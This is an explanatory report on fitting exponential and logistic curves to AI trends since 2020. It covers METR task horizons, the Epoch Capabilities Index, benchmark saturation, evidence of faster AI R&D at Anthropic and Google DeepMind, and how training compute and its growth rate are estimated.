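# Fitting exponential and logistic curves to AI trends since 2020

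## Exponential and logistic curves, and the AI trends they are fitted to

Since 2020, the computing used to train the largest AI models has risen quickly, and so have the models' test scores and the length of the tasks they can complete. To forecast such a trend, people usually fit a curve to it, which means choosing an equation with a few adjustable numbers, called parameters, and searching for the values that bring it closest to the measurements. The two most common equations are the exponential and the logistic. An exponential curve grows by a constant percentage per unit of time. A logistic curve starts out almost identically, then slows and flattens out at a fixed ceiling, forming a stretched S. It is the most common example of a sigmoid, or S-curve, which is any curve that first accelerates and then levels off.

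Exponential and logistic curves look alike at first, so the same rising points can fit either continued exponential growth or the lower half of an S-shaped curve. The most public dispute over this concerns data from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, that estimates the length of tasks AI systems can complete. METR fits an exponential curve to its data. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a sigmoid (S-shaped) curve to the same data and argued that the data support a coming plateau about as well as continued growth. METR takes the opposite view in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, stating that a logistic curve fits badly because the data do not yet show growth slowing.

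Neither side's argument requires growth to continue forever. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander calls the slogan "All exponentials eventually become sigmoids" annoying but technically true, since every process eventually runs into physical or practical limits. He objects that the slogan comes without a date. Ge and colleagues call continued exponential improvement plausible and concede that data alone cannot rule out either curve. The two sides disagree on the narrower question of whether the data collected so far contain any information about when growth will slow and how high the ceiling is.

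### The two equations

Write y for the quantity and t for time. Exponential growth follows

dy/dt = ry

The left side, dy/dt, is how fast y is rising at a given moment, in units such as deer per year or operations per year. The constant r is the growth rate. Because r multiplies y, a quantity twice as large rises twice as fast. Dividing both sides by y leaves r alone on the right, so the percentage growth rate never changes. The solution is y = y₀e^(rt), where y₀ is the starting value and e is about 2.718.

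The logistic equation has one extra bracket:

dy/dt = ry(1 − y/K)

K is the ceiling. The Belgian mathematician Pierre François Verhulst devised the equation in the 1830s to describe populations. Ecologists still call K the carrying capacity, which the calculus notes *The Logistic Equation* define as the population size the available resources can just support. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) splits the right-hand side into a growth term, ry, and a damping term, the bracket. While y is much smaller than K, the bracket is close to 1 and the equation is almost the same as the exponential one. As y approaches K, the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth stops.

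The r in a logistic equation is therefore the rate at which the quantity would grow without a ceiling, which can be far from the observed rate. The textbook publisher OpenStax illustrates this with the white-tailed deer of Kentucky. A herd with plenty to eat and no hunters doubles every three years, which makes r about 0.23 per year. Under the logistic equation, a herd with the same r that is already close to its carrying capacity will fall far short of doubling over the next three years.

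To compare the curves, we can also divide the logistic equation by y. This gives a percentage growth rate of r(1 − y/K), which depends only on the fraction of the ceiling K that the quantity has reached. The right-hand column below is for a quantity whose initial doubling time (the time it needs to double at its current growth rate) was six months.

| Level, as a share of the ceiling | Percentage growth rate, as a share of r | Doubling time at that rate |
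|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 6.1 months |
| 10% | 90% | 6.7 months |
| 25% | 75% | 8 months |
| 50% | 50% | 12 months |
| 90% | 10% | 60 months |

At a tenth of the ceiling, the percentage growth rate has fallen by a tenth, which noisy measurements would easily hide. At half the ceiling, the rate has fallen by half and the curve reaches its inflection point, where absolute growth per year stops rising and starts to fall. Absolute growth peaks there because it is proportional to y times the bracket in the equation. The bracket shrinks as y rises, and the product is zero at y = 0 and y = K and largest midway. The curve falls below the original exponential well before the inflection point, and by that point it is at only half the level the exponential would have reached.

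The bracket shrinks as y rises, so a single logistic curve never speeds up in percentage terms, even while it adds more each year than it did the year before. If the doubling times in a series are really getting shorter, and noise is not the cause, then neither an exponential nor a single logistic describes it. Growth like this, whose percentage rate rises, is called superexponential. An extreme example is the hyperbola y = A/(T − t), with A and T constant, whose doubling times shorten so fast that the curve reaches infinity at the date T. No real quantity can do that, so a hyperbola that fits well must stop fitting before T. Several logistic curves in succession can also produce a speed-up for a while, if each new one climbs faster than the last.

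The logistic curve is symmetric about its inflection point. The Gompertz curve, another sigmoid popular for adoption data and tumour growth, is asymmetric. Its absolute growth peaks earlier, at about 37% of the ceiling, and then declines more gradually. The ceiling is therefore hard to estimate from the inflection point alone, since it is twice the level at that point for a logistic curve and about 2.7 times for a Gompertz curve.

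### Logarithmic charts and straight-line fits

On an ordinary chart, equal distances up the vertical axis represent equal amounts. On a logarithmic chart they represent equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 takes as much room as the step from 10 to 100. The logarithm of y₀e^(rt) is log y₀ + rt, so exponential growth becomes a straight line with slope r. A logistic curve on the same chart bends downwards throughout, imperceptibly at first and most sharply around its inflection point. Superexponential growth bends upwards. These differences are much harder to see on an ordinary chart, because all three curves rise steeply and the latest few points are much larger than the earlier ones.

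Authors report the slope of such a line in several equivalent notations. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from a research organisation that tracks the field, gives the growth of training compute as 5× a year, a doubling every 5.2 months, and 0.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year. The number of doublings in a year is the n for which 2ⁿ = 5, so n = ln 5 / ln 2 = 1.609 / 0.693 = 2.32, and each doubling takes 12 / 2.32 = 5.2 months. The number of orders of magnitude a year is log₁₀ 5 = 0.70. In the exponential equation the same growth has r = ln 5 = 1.61 per year, and in general the doubling time is ln 2 / r. Growth of 5× a year is also an increase of 400% a year, which differs from r because r compounds continuously, while the 400% compares the end of a year with its beginning.

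Real data points scatter around the line, so the analyst has to estimate its slope. The standard method, log-linear regression, takes the logarithm of every measurement and then finds the straight line that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances to the points (ordinary least squares). For METR's data, Ge and colleagues write the line as log h = β₀ + β₁d, where h is the length of task that a model can complete and d is the model's release date. Undoing the logarithm gives h = exp(β₀ + β₁d), an exponential with β₁ in place of r.

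A projection in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) follows these steps on a small scale. It uses the ten models with "gpt" in their names from METR's dataset of 32 models released between February 2019 and November 2025. The paper divides each model's task length by that of GPT-4, converts the release dates into days since the first one, takes logarithms and fits a line by ordinary least squares. Dividing by GPT-4's value doesn't affect the estimated growth rate, because dividing every measurement by the same number shifts the line vertically on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope.

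Taking logarithms changes which errors matter. On a logarithmic scale, missing by a factor of two counts the same whether the true value is one minute or ten hours. On the raw scale, predicting two minutes instead of one gives a squared error of 1, while predicting twenty hours instead of ten gives 360,000 (in minutes squared), so the early points hardly affect the fit. Two analysts with the same data can prefer different curves for this reason alone. METR fitted its exponential to logarithms, whereas Ge and colleagues fitted their sigmoid to raw values.

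A straight line fitted on a log scale has a slope whatever the true shape of the data. If growth has been slowing, that slope is an average of the faster early rate and the slower recent one, and the points will tend to lie above the line in the middle and below it at both ends. Superexponential growth produces the reverse pattern. These patterns are worth checking for before trusting the slope, though with a dozen or so scattered points a gentle curve is hard to tell from chance.

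Fitting a logistic curve is nearly as easy when the ceiling K is known, for instance because a test has a top mark of 100%. The quantity log(y/(K − y)) then rises in a straight line with slope r, so the same regression works. When K is unknown, the analyst has to estimate it along with r and the date of the inflection point. Sandberg and colleagues show that data from before the inflection point usually contain too little information to do this.

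### Adoption, single designs and whole fields

Writers on technology use "S-curve" to mean several different things, and people arguing about AI often cite evidence for one of them to support a claim about another.

The best-established use of the logistic curve is for adoption, the number of people or firms that have taken up a product. Nearly all modern theories of adoption include an S-curve of users against time, according to *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (2018), which traces the idea to work by Griliches, Mansfield and Rogers in the 1950s and 1960s. *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (Woo and Magee, 2017) describes the "epidemic" account, in which people take up a product through the influence of those who already have it. New adoptions then depend on the number of existing adopters, represented by ry in the logistic equation,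 and on the share of the market that has not yet adopted, represented by the bracket. The ceiling is the number of potential buyers.

Woo and Magee's figures for American households show the pattern. Refrigerators went on sale in 1918 and took about 13 years to reach 10% of households, six more to reach 30%, and another five to reach 50%. The number of households adopting them each year was still rising, but the percentage growth rate was already falling, since ownership tripled over those six years and then grew by two-thirds over the next five.

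A second use of the logistic curve is to describe how one design's performance improves as engineers refine it. Physics or engineering sets the ceiling in this case, rather than the number of potential customers. A propeller aircraft, for example, gets faster with each round of improvement until the propeller itself limits its speed.

A whole field can keep improving after one design levels off, because new designs replace old ones. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) tracks a field's performance by keeping only the record-breaking points, whichever design, product generation or company set them, and models the result as an exponential. Alexander describes the airspeed record as the work of three or four generations of technology, including propellers and turbojets, each of which improved until it hit its own limits and a better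 one took over. A field can still level off if no new design arrives, as the airspeed record did at about 3,500 km/h when there was no longer the economic or regulatory will to develop a successor.

Slowing adoption of a product doesn't imply that its performance is improving more slowly. Woo and Magee found no such link among the 18 products they studied. The AI trends in this report mostly track the performance of the leading models, whatever method produced them, so they are comparable to the airspeed record. A count of ChatGPT's users would instead measure adoption, as refrigerator ownership does.

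### Three AI series

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It measures what a developer puts into a model, not how well the model performs. It has no inherent upper limit, although money, chips and electricity all constrain it in practice.

A benchmark score is typically the percentage of a fixed set of questions that a model answers correctly. It cannot pass 100%, so a rising score must eventually level off, even if the ability behind it does not. To track progress for longer than one test allows, researchers combine many tests into an index. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this with an item-response model, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation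 and validity of AI time horizons* that merging so many benchmarks leaves the index with no tie to an outside unit such as minutes, which makes a given number of points harder to interpret.

METR's time horizon is meant to be a measure with an everyday unit and no built-in maximum. It is the task length, measured by how long a skilled human takes, at which an AI system is predicted to succeed with a stated probability, usually 50%. A system with a two-hour horizon at 50% should succeed about half the time on tasks that take such a person two hours. The time the system itself takes is not counted. METR finds each horizon with a logistic curve that plots one model's chance of success against task length. This often causes confusion, but the curve has no bearing on whether horizons follow a logistic curve over the years.

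METR was still publishing new capability measurements in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported them in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and added in their title that those capabilities are "getting harder to measure". The day after their post appeared, Naam (2026) argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overstate the length of task that AI can handle in real research work. Naam's objection is to the measure, so a better-fitting curve would not answer it.

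## Choosing a scale for benchmark scores and capability indexes

The choice of vertical axis can determine a curve's shape regardless of the data. Benchmark scores are the clearest example, since they cannot exceed 100% and so must level off however much the models improve.

Within about a year, models scored near the maximum on tests that looked hard in 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (September 2024) reported that GPT-4o scored about 12% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult exam for secondary-school students, and about 50% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* (December 2025) reported that the newer model scored 100% on the 2025 edition of the exam and 92% on GPQA Diamond. Researchers call such tests saturated, meaning they can still identify a weak model but can hardly rank two strong ones.

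### How steady progress produces an S-shaped score

Suppose that the ability of the best model, C, rises by exactly 10 points a year, and that its score on a test depends only on the gap between C and the test's difficulty, D:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This is a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. The slope α sets how fast the score rises as ability passes the difficulty, and it is large when the questions are about equally hard. The table uses α = 0.2 per point and difficulties of 115 for the first test and 140 for the second.

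| Year | Ability | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 5% | 0.03% |
| 1 | 110 | 27% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 120 | 73% | 2% |
| 3 | 130 | 95% | 12% |
| 4 | 140 | 99% | 50% |
| 5 | 150 | 99.9% | 88% |

Someone who followed only the first test would see progress speed up, peak in the second year and nearly stop by the fourth, although ability rose by the same amount every year. A logistic curve would fit the scores perfectly, with K at 100% and r at 2 per year (the 10 points a year multiplied by α). Neither number would help to forecast the models' progress, because the ceiling belongs to the test and r mixes the speed of progress with the spread of difficulty among the questions. Scores on the second test start to climb in year 3. A chart of both tests would show one S-curve following another, as with propellers and jets, except that here test designers created the succession.

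The flat stretch at the bottom of the curve also hides progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-1 and GPT-2, which would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable.

Plotting log(score/(100% − score)) should straighten the curve again, but noise near the top makes this unreliable. On a 200-question test, one extra correct answer corresponds to a tenth of a point of ability (about four days of progress) at a score of 50%, but 3.5 points (about four months) at 99%. The true maximum may also be unknown. Ho and colleagues note that errors in a benchmark can keep scores below 100%, while guessing raises the floor of a four-option test to about 25%. If faulty questions cap a test at 95% and the analyst assumes a maximum of 100%, the transformed score will still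 flatten.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins many tests

Epoch AI introduced the ECI in October 2025 and bases it on at least four benchmark scores per model. The method comes from Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. They apply the equation above to every model and every benchmark at once:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

Here σ is the same S-shaped function. Each model m has one ability, C_m, and each benchmark b has a difficulty, D_b, and a slope, α_b. Only the scores are known. The paper uses 1,324 of them, covering about a fifth of the possible pairs of 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The fitting program starts with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them together to minimize the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. An ordinary item-response model would use the answer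 to each question, but many developers publish only averages, so the paper uses those.

Different tests can be put on the same scale when some models have taken more than one of them. In the example above, suppose a weaker model has only a 27% score on the first test, and a stronger model has only an 88% score on the second. They can't be compared directly, but they can be compared through a third model that scored 95% on the first test and 12% on the second. If the slopes are known, the first test places the third model 20 points above the weaker model, and the second test places it 20 points below the stronger one, so the weaker and stronger models are 40 points apart. The slopes also come from overlap, because two models that have both taken the same pair of tests show how strongly each test's scores respond to the same difference in ability. To keep enough links between tests, the paper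 drops any model with three or fewer benchmark results.

The equation contains only differences, C − D, multiplied by a slope. Adding 50 to every ability and difficulty changes no predicted score, and neither does doubling them all while halving the slopes. The data therefore cannot determine the zero point or the size of a unit, so somebody has to choose them. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an old and easy language test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The published ECI instead fixes the scores of two models. According to Globaia, whose website charts the index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet always scores 130 and GPT-5 always scores 150. A point is thus one-twentieth of the gap between these two models, much as a degree Celsius was once a hundredth of the gap between the melting point of ice and the boiling point of water. Each extra point multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by a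 factor that is constant within a test but differs between tests.

When Ho and colleagues dropped random sets of benchmarks a hundred times, the growth of the best score stayed close to 0.54 of their units a year, with 95% of the estimates between 0.43 and 0.64. One unit is about 24 ECI points, so the best score grew by roughly 13 points a year. On individual tests, however, some models' results differed from the predictions. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. A single number averages over such strengths, and the average depends on which tests people have chosen to write.

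### The trend in the index

The scores fall close to a straight line over time, although the method does not force them to, since it does not use release dates. Epoch AI fitted a line to the 13 record-setting models from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and found growth of 14 points a year. These are reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. A separate line through ten earlier or contemporary non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, rises by 6 points a year.

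The two lines overlap for several months, so 6 points a year is the pace of one type of model, not quite that of the whole field before reasoning models. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the whole field gained about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards, but warned that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain.

Any two halves of a noisy series will have somewhat different slopes, so the apparent speed-up needed a test. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight candidate curves. Three were built from straight lines: a single line, a pair of separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and a line that could bend once at a date chosen by the data. The other five steepened continuously, and the most extreme was a hyperbola. The researchers fitted each curve to the data up to an early cut-off (June 2024 for the ECI), measured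 its error on the following six months of results, then moved the cut-off forward by one observation and repeated the process. This out-of-sample test gives a poor score to a curve that fits the old points closely but predicts new ones badly.

The pair of lines predicted best on three of the four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. Reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models and started from a higher level. A single straight line predicted best on the fourth measure, which is built from a machine-learning test called WeirdML V2. That test allows a model only five attempts at working code and no outside tools, and it had only about a year of data from before the change. Epoch cautions that the three measures with a speed-up rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and developers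 can train models for such tasks.

The evidence for a faster pace is stronger than the evidence for a sudden break. On each measure, some of the steepening curves predicted nearly as well as the pair of lines, and Epoch concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate. The researchers also knew about reasoning models when they chose which curves to test, so the winning curve benefited from information that no forecaster had in early 2024.

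Searching for a break without such a label is even riskier. Ho and colleagues simulated data in which progress never sped up, and their procedure falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of cases on average. On the real data, they estimated a break in April 2024, with growth 1.95 times as fast afterwards. That is five months before the first reasoning models appeared, so either the date is imprecise or something else had already begun to speed up progress.

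Scores from late 2026 lie above the line that Epoch AI fitted to data downloaded on 1 September. Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, against 169 for the previous leader, GPT-6 Astra. Six days later, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the new record. The line reached about 168 in the week of Fable 5.2's release, with a 90% prediction interval from 164 to 174. The new record was about five months ahead of the trend and at the top of the interval. The comparison is a little rough, because Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as results arrive, and old scores can move by a few points.

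In the months before, a forecaster looking for a plateau could instead have seen the start of one. No model in the September data had beaten the 162.5 that Claude Fable 5 scored on 9 June, while the fitted line had risen to 165 by the end of August.

### Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's own measurements

Developers can see a trend earlier than the public because they test models before release. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

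The earlier period began around the break that Epoch had found, so this would be a second speed-up. Other defensible analyses gave estimates ranging from a factor of 1.1, which is almost no change, to 2.9. Adding other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that this could be because Anthropic's older scores were too low, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Overall, METR judged that the pace had doubled, but it would not have been surprised by a true factor near 1.3 or 3.

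Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that data from public models alone could also reflect a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos model, followed by progress at the old rate. Including unreleased internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and, in Mowshowitz's view, ruled out that explanation. The two explanations lead to different forecasts because a jump raises the trend line by a fixed amount, whereas a steeper slope moves further above the old line every month.

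METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors, and added that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations. The published index scores are therefore the part of the argument that outsiders can check, and simulations by Ho and colleagues show that a search for acceleration on such an index can easily produce a false positive.

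Google DeepMind looked for the same thing, but its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026), the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and a larger organisational effort.

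By late November the company's tone had changed. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. This need not contradict the October finding. AI assistance could be keeping an index on its earlier trend while other sources of progress weaken, or it could have begun to matter only after the report's data were collected.

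The two companies' results don't contradict each other, because they concern different models and the two internal indexes have no common scale. An outsider can compare each company's pace only with its own earlier pace.

### What a straight line on an index means

As Nguyen and Fithian pointed out, the ECI has no outside unit, so a critic can object that a straight line on it shows neither linear nor exponential growth in anything else. Naam asks in his November essay whether the ECI is exponential. The index alone is not enough to tell, because percentage growth requires a true zero and the ECI has none. If one model scores 140 and a later one scores 154, the rise looks like 10%. If Epoch had put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 0 and GPT-5 at 20, the same two models would score 10 and 24, and the rise would look like 140%.

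The next table shows five hypothetical models, released a year apart, on three scales. The task lengths double every four months, and the test has a difficulty of 168.

| Year | Index | Task length | Score on one test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140 | 1 minute | 1.5% |
| 1 | 154 | 8 minutes | 11% |
| 2 | 168 | 64 minutes | 50% |
| 3 | 182 | 512 minutes | 89% |
| 4 | 196 | 4,096 minutes | 98.5% |

All three columns rank the models in the same order, but the first follows a straight line, the second an exponential and the third a logistic curve with a ceiling. Epoch faced this problem when it compared its four measures. It took the logarithm of METR's time horizons before fitting any curves, so an exponential on the log scale would be an exponential of an exponential in minutes.

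Calling progress on the ECI exponential therefore requires converting its points into another quantity. Ho and colleagues used METR's data to convert ability into task length. A formula in which task length grows exponentially with ability fit METR's time horizons well (R² = 0.85, where 1 is a perfect fit), and it translates their ability trend into task lengths that double about every four months. Naam disputes the results of such conversions. He calculates that, at 80% success, task lengths inferred from the ECI are 33 times what OpenAI measures for the same models in its own research work, and 41 times what Google measures. If the conversion fails outside the tasks used to derive it, the index still rises in a straight line, but that does not imply exponential growth in hours of real work.

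Even the straightness of the index's trend depends on how the index assumes scores relate to ability. Ho and colleagues tried replacing its S-shaped function with a ramp, in which the score rises linearly with ability between 0% and 100%. The ramp fitted the benchmark data just as well (R² of 0.868 against 0.864), but the two functions imply different amounts of progress near the top of a test. Going from 95% to 99% takes as much extra ability as going from 50% to 84% with the S-shaped function, but only as much as going from 50% to 54% with the ramp. Benchmark scores alone do not show which function is right, so they cannot establish that ability grows in a straight line.

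Some conclusions are sturdier. Let y = f(C) be any new scale on which a more able model always scores higher, with f a smooth function. The speed on the new scale is

dy/dt = f′(C) × dC/dt

where f′(C) is the amount of stretching at that level of ability. If progress suddenly doubles in pace, ability is the same just before and just after the change, so the stretching is the same too and cancels out of the ratio. A sudden doubling on the ECI is a doubling on every such scale. A gradual change has no such protection, because the models reach a different part of the scale in the meantime. In the table, the test score rises four times as fast in the second year as in the first, although the index never changes pace.

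METR's ratio of 1.9 lies between these cases. It would be the same if Anthropic multiplied all its scores by ten. But it compares average speeds over many months and a wide range of ability, so an index that spaced scores further apart at higher ability could produce some of the speedup. Evidence of a sharp bend near October 2025 would reduce that worry.

Time lags are the same on every scale that keeps the models in the same order. If one developer matches another's score six months later on one of these scales, it does so on all of them. A complete halt in progress also appears on all of them, because a model that is no better than its predecessor cannot score higher on any. Whether scores gradually approach a ceiling depends on the scale, since the third column of the table has a ceiling and the first does not.

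### Telling a full test from stalled models

If a benchmark score flattens at 95%, the models have probably answered nearly all the questions, or nearly all those with correct answer keys. If it flattens at 60%, many answerable questions remain, so the cause may be the models themselves. When models that differ widely on other tests score within a point or two of each other, the test no longer separates them. When models from different companies all give the same "wrong" answer to a question, the answer key may be wrong.

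The most useful check is to compare scores on a harder test over the same period. In the first example above, scores rose only 4 percentage points on the first test between years 3 and 4, but 38 on the second. If the models had stopped improving, scores on both tests would have levelled off. The harder test must not be so hard that every model scores near zero, because its scores would then look flat even if the models were improving.

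An index delays saturation but doesn't prevent it, because the ECI can rank the best models only if some of its tests are still hard for them. In Epoch AI's data, the 90% interval was about 3 points wide for o3 in April 2025 and more than 6 points wide for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Part of the widening occurs because scores far above or below those of the two reference models are less certain, and GPT-4's interval is wider still. A shortage of hard tests would also widen the intervals. If the ECI flattened while its intervals widened and models scored near the maximum on most of its tests, it would need harder tests. Flattening with narrow intervals and many unsolved questions would more likely mean that the models were improving more slowly.

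## Measuring the growth of training compute

Training compute avoids the problems of scale that affect benchmark scores because it has a true zero and a physical unit, so the figures for two models can be compared as a ratio. However, developers rarely publish these figures. Most points on a chart of training compute are outsiders' estimates, and errors in them can change the slope of the fitted line.

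### Estimating an undisclosed figure

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the documentation for its model database, describes two main methods. The first is to count operations. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each of the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. That makes two operations per parameter to produce a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, so

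training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Text is counted each time the model trains on it. For models called mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, the formula includes only the active parameters.

Epoch illustrates the count with the model from *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The model was trained on 300,000 batches of 25,000 tokens, or 7.5 billion tokens in total. Adding up the operations layer by layer gives 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The shortcut formula, with 213 million parameters, gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. This estimate is too high mainly because some of the parameters are entries in a table for looking up words, which takes almost no arithmetic.

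The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that a real training run achieves. It is typically 30–50% for large runs, because chips sit idle while data moves from memory and between chips. OpenAI disclosed that training its image model iGPT-L took the equivalent of one V100 chip running for roughly 2,500 days. A V100 can perform 125 × 10¹² operations a second. At 30% utilisation, and with 86,400 seconds in a day, the training run used about 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

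If a developer reveals almost nothing about a model's training, Epoch can estimate the compute from benchmark scores. It fits S-shaped curves of score against compute for models whose compute is known, then finds the amount of compute that matches the undisclosed model's scores. This method will overestimate the compute of any developer whose algorithms are more efficient than those of the reference models. The estimates are also useless for studying how compute affects scores, and Epoch advises excluding them from such analyses.

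Epoch gives each figure a 90% error band of a factor of 3, 10 or 31. An estimate falls in the narrowest band if utilisation is the only unknown. GPT-4 is in the widest because its estimate relies on second-hand reports of how long training took and on what hardware. *AI leaders say they want transparency* (Bachler, 2026) points out that companies reported only a few of the plotted figures themselves. *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) adds that half of the models, including nearly all the leading models of the past year, have no estimate.

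Errors unrelated to a model's date mostly add scatter around the line, but errors that grow over time change its slope. This is a risk because developers disclose less now than they did in 2020. Six years of growth at 5× a year multiplies compute by about 15,600. If the starting figure were right and the final one were ten times too high, the true rate would be 3.4× a year.

### The rate since 2020

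Epoch AI currently estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, with a 90% interval from 4× to 6×. The sample includes models that were among the five largest by training compute when they were released. Epoch AI puts the total increase along this trend at about 10,000-fold. The largest run it lists is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The estimated growth rate depends on which models are sampled. The table lists this estimate alongside results that Epoch AI published in 2024, using data through May of that year. A "notable" model is one that was highly cited, set a record on a recognised benchmark, had historical importance or reached many users.

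| Sample | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7× to 4.6× |
| Ten largest at release | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9× to 5.7× |
| Ten largest at release, two outliers removed | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× | 3.6× to 4.9× |
| All notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5× | 7.4× to 12.2× |
| Ten largest language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0× | 3.1× to 7.3× |
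| Five largest language models | since 2020 | 5× | 4× to 6× |

The 9.5× rate is the easiest to misuse. Language models started out much smaller than the largest AI systems of their day and caught up with them around 2020, about when OpenAI released GPT-3. Until then, they could grow faster than the frontier could sustain, so a forecast that continued at 9.5× would have been far too high.

The number of models in the "largest" group has little effect on the estimated growth rate. Epoch tried every number from 5 to 20 and found rates between 5.2× and 5.4×. The rule for choosing the models has a larger effect. An earlier rule, which selected models well above the average of their time, gives 3.7× over the same years. Epoch also removed two outliers, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, game-playing systems that used enormous amounts of computing to simulate games. Keeping them raises the starting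 level of the recent period and lowers its growth rate from 4.2× to 3.3×.

A shorter window gives a more current but less precise estimate of growth. For notable models released after February 2022, Epoch found that training compute grew 4.4× a year, with an interval from 1.5× to 11.8×. From 2010 to June 2020, it grew 3.2× a year for all notable models and 6.9× for the ten largest, compared with long-run averages of 4.1× and 5.3×. Growth therefore sped up for notable models overall and slowed for the largest, so the choice of start date affects the two estimates differently.

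Another option is to include only models that set a new record for training compute. Poleg's *Frontier training compute* does this by charting the running maximum of Epoch's estimates. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020, and Grok 4 took about 1,700 times as much in July 2025, which implies growth of 4.3× a year. This is lower than the top-five rate, probably because GPT-3 was unusually large for its time, which makes the starting point high. A growth rate calculated from two records also depends entirely on those two estimates.

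Grok 4 provides an out-of-sample test because it came out more than a year after Epoch's 2024 data ended. Epoch had recommended assuming growth of 4× to 5× a year. Growth at those rates from GPT-3 would put the largest run in July 2025 between 3.6 × 10²⁶ and 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and the estimate for Grok 4 falls inside that range. Growing at the same rates from Grok 4, the largest run would reach at least 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP by July 2026. Grok 4 is still the largest known run in Epoch's list of findings, which accompanies datasets from that month. Either growth at the top has slowed, or a larger run has taken place but too little is public to estimate its compute.

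### Chips, speed and training time

Training compute can grow through more chips, faster chips or longer runs. More chips have contributed most since 2018, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. Superintelligence's *AI supercomputers double their performance every 9 months*, a newsletter report on an Epoch study, says that the number of chips in leading AI supercomputers grew 1.6× a year and their total performance 2.5× a year, so performance per chip also grew about 1.6× a year. Epoch AI estimates from 38 leading language models that training time grew 1.4× a year (interval 1.3× to 1.5×).

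Multiplied together, these three factors give 3.5× a year, less than the headline rate of 5×. They come from different samples and periods, and a leading developer can also devote a larger share of its biggest cluster to a single run. Spending data give 5.2× a year, which is closer to the headline rate. This is the product of growth in training costs, at 3.5× a year, and growth in the performance per dollar of AI chips, at 1.49× a year since 2023.

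Training time can't keep growing at this rate, because a long run commits the developer to methods and hardware that become outdated. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date. While it waits to begin, the available chips and algorithms improve at a combined rate g, but a run already under way gets no benefit from them. A run of length T must begin T before the deadline, so its result is proportional to

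T × e^(−gT)

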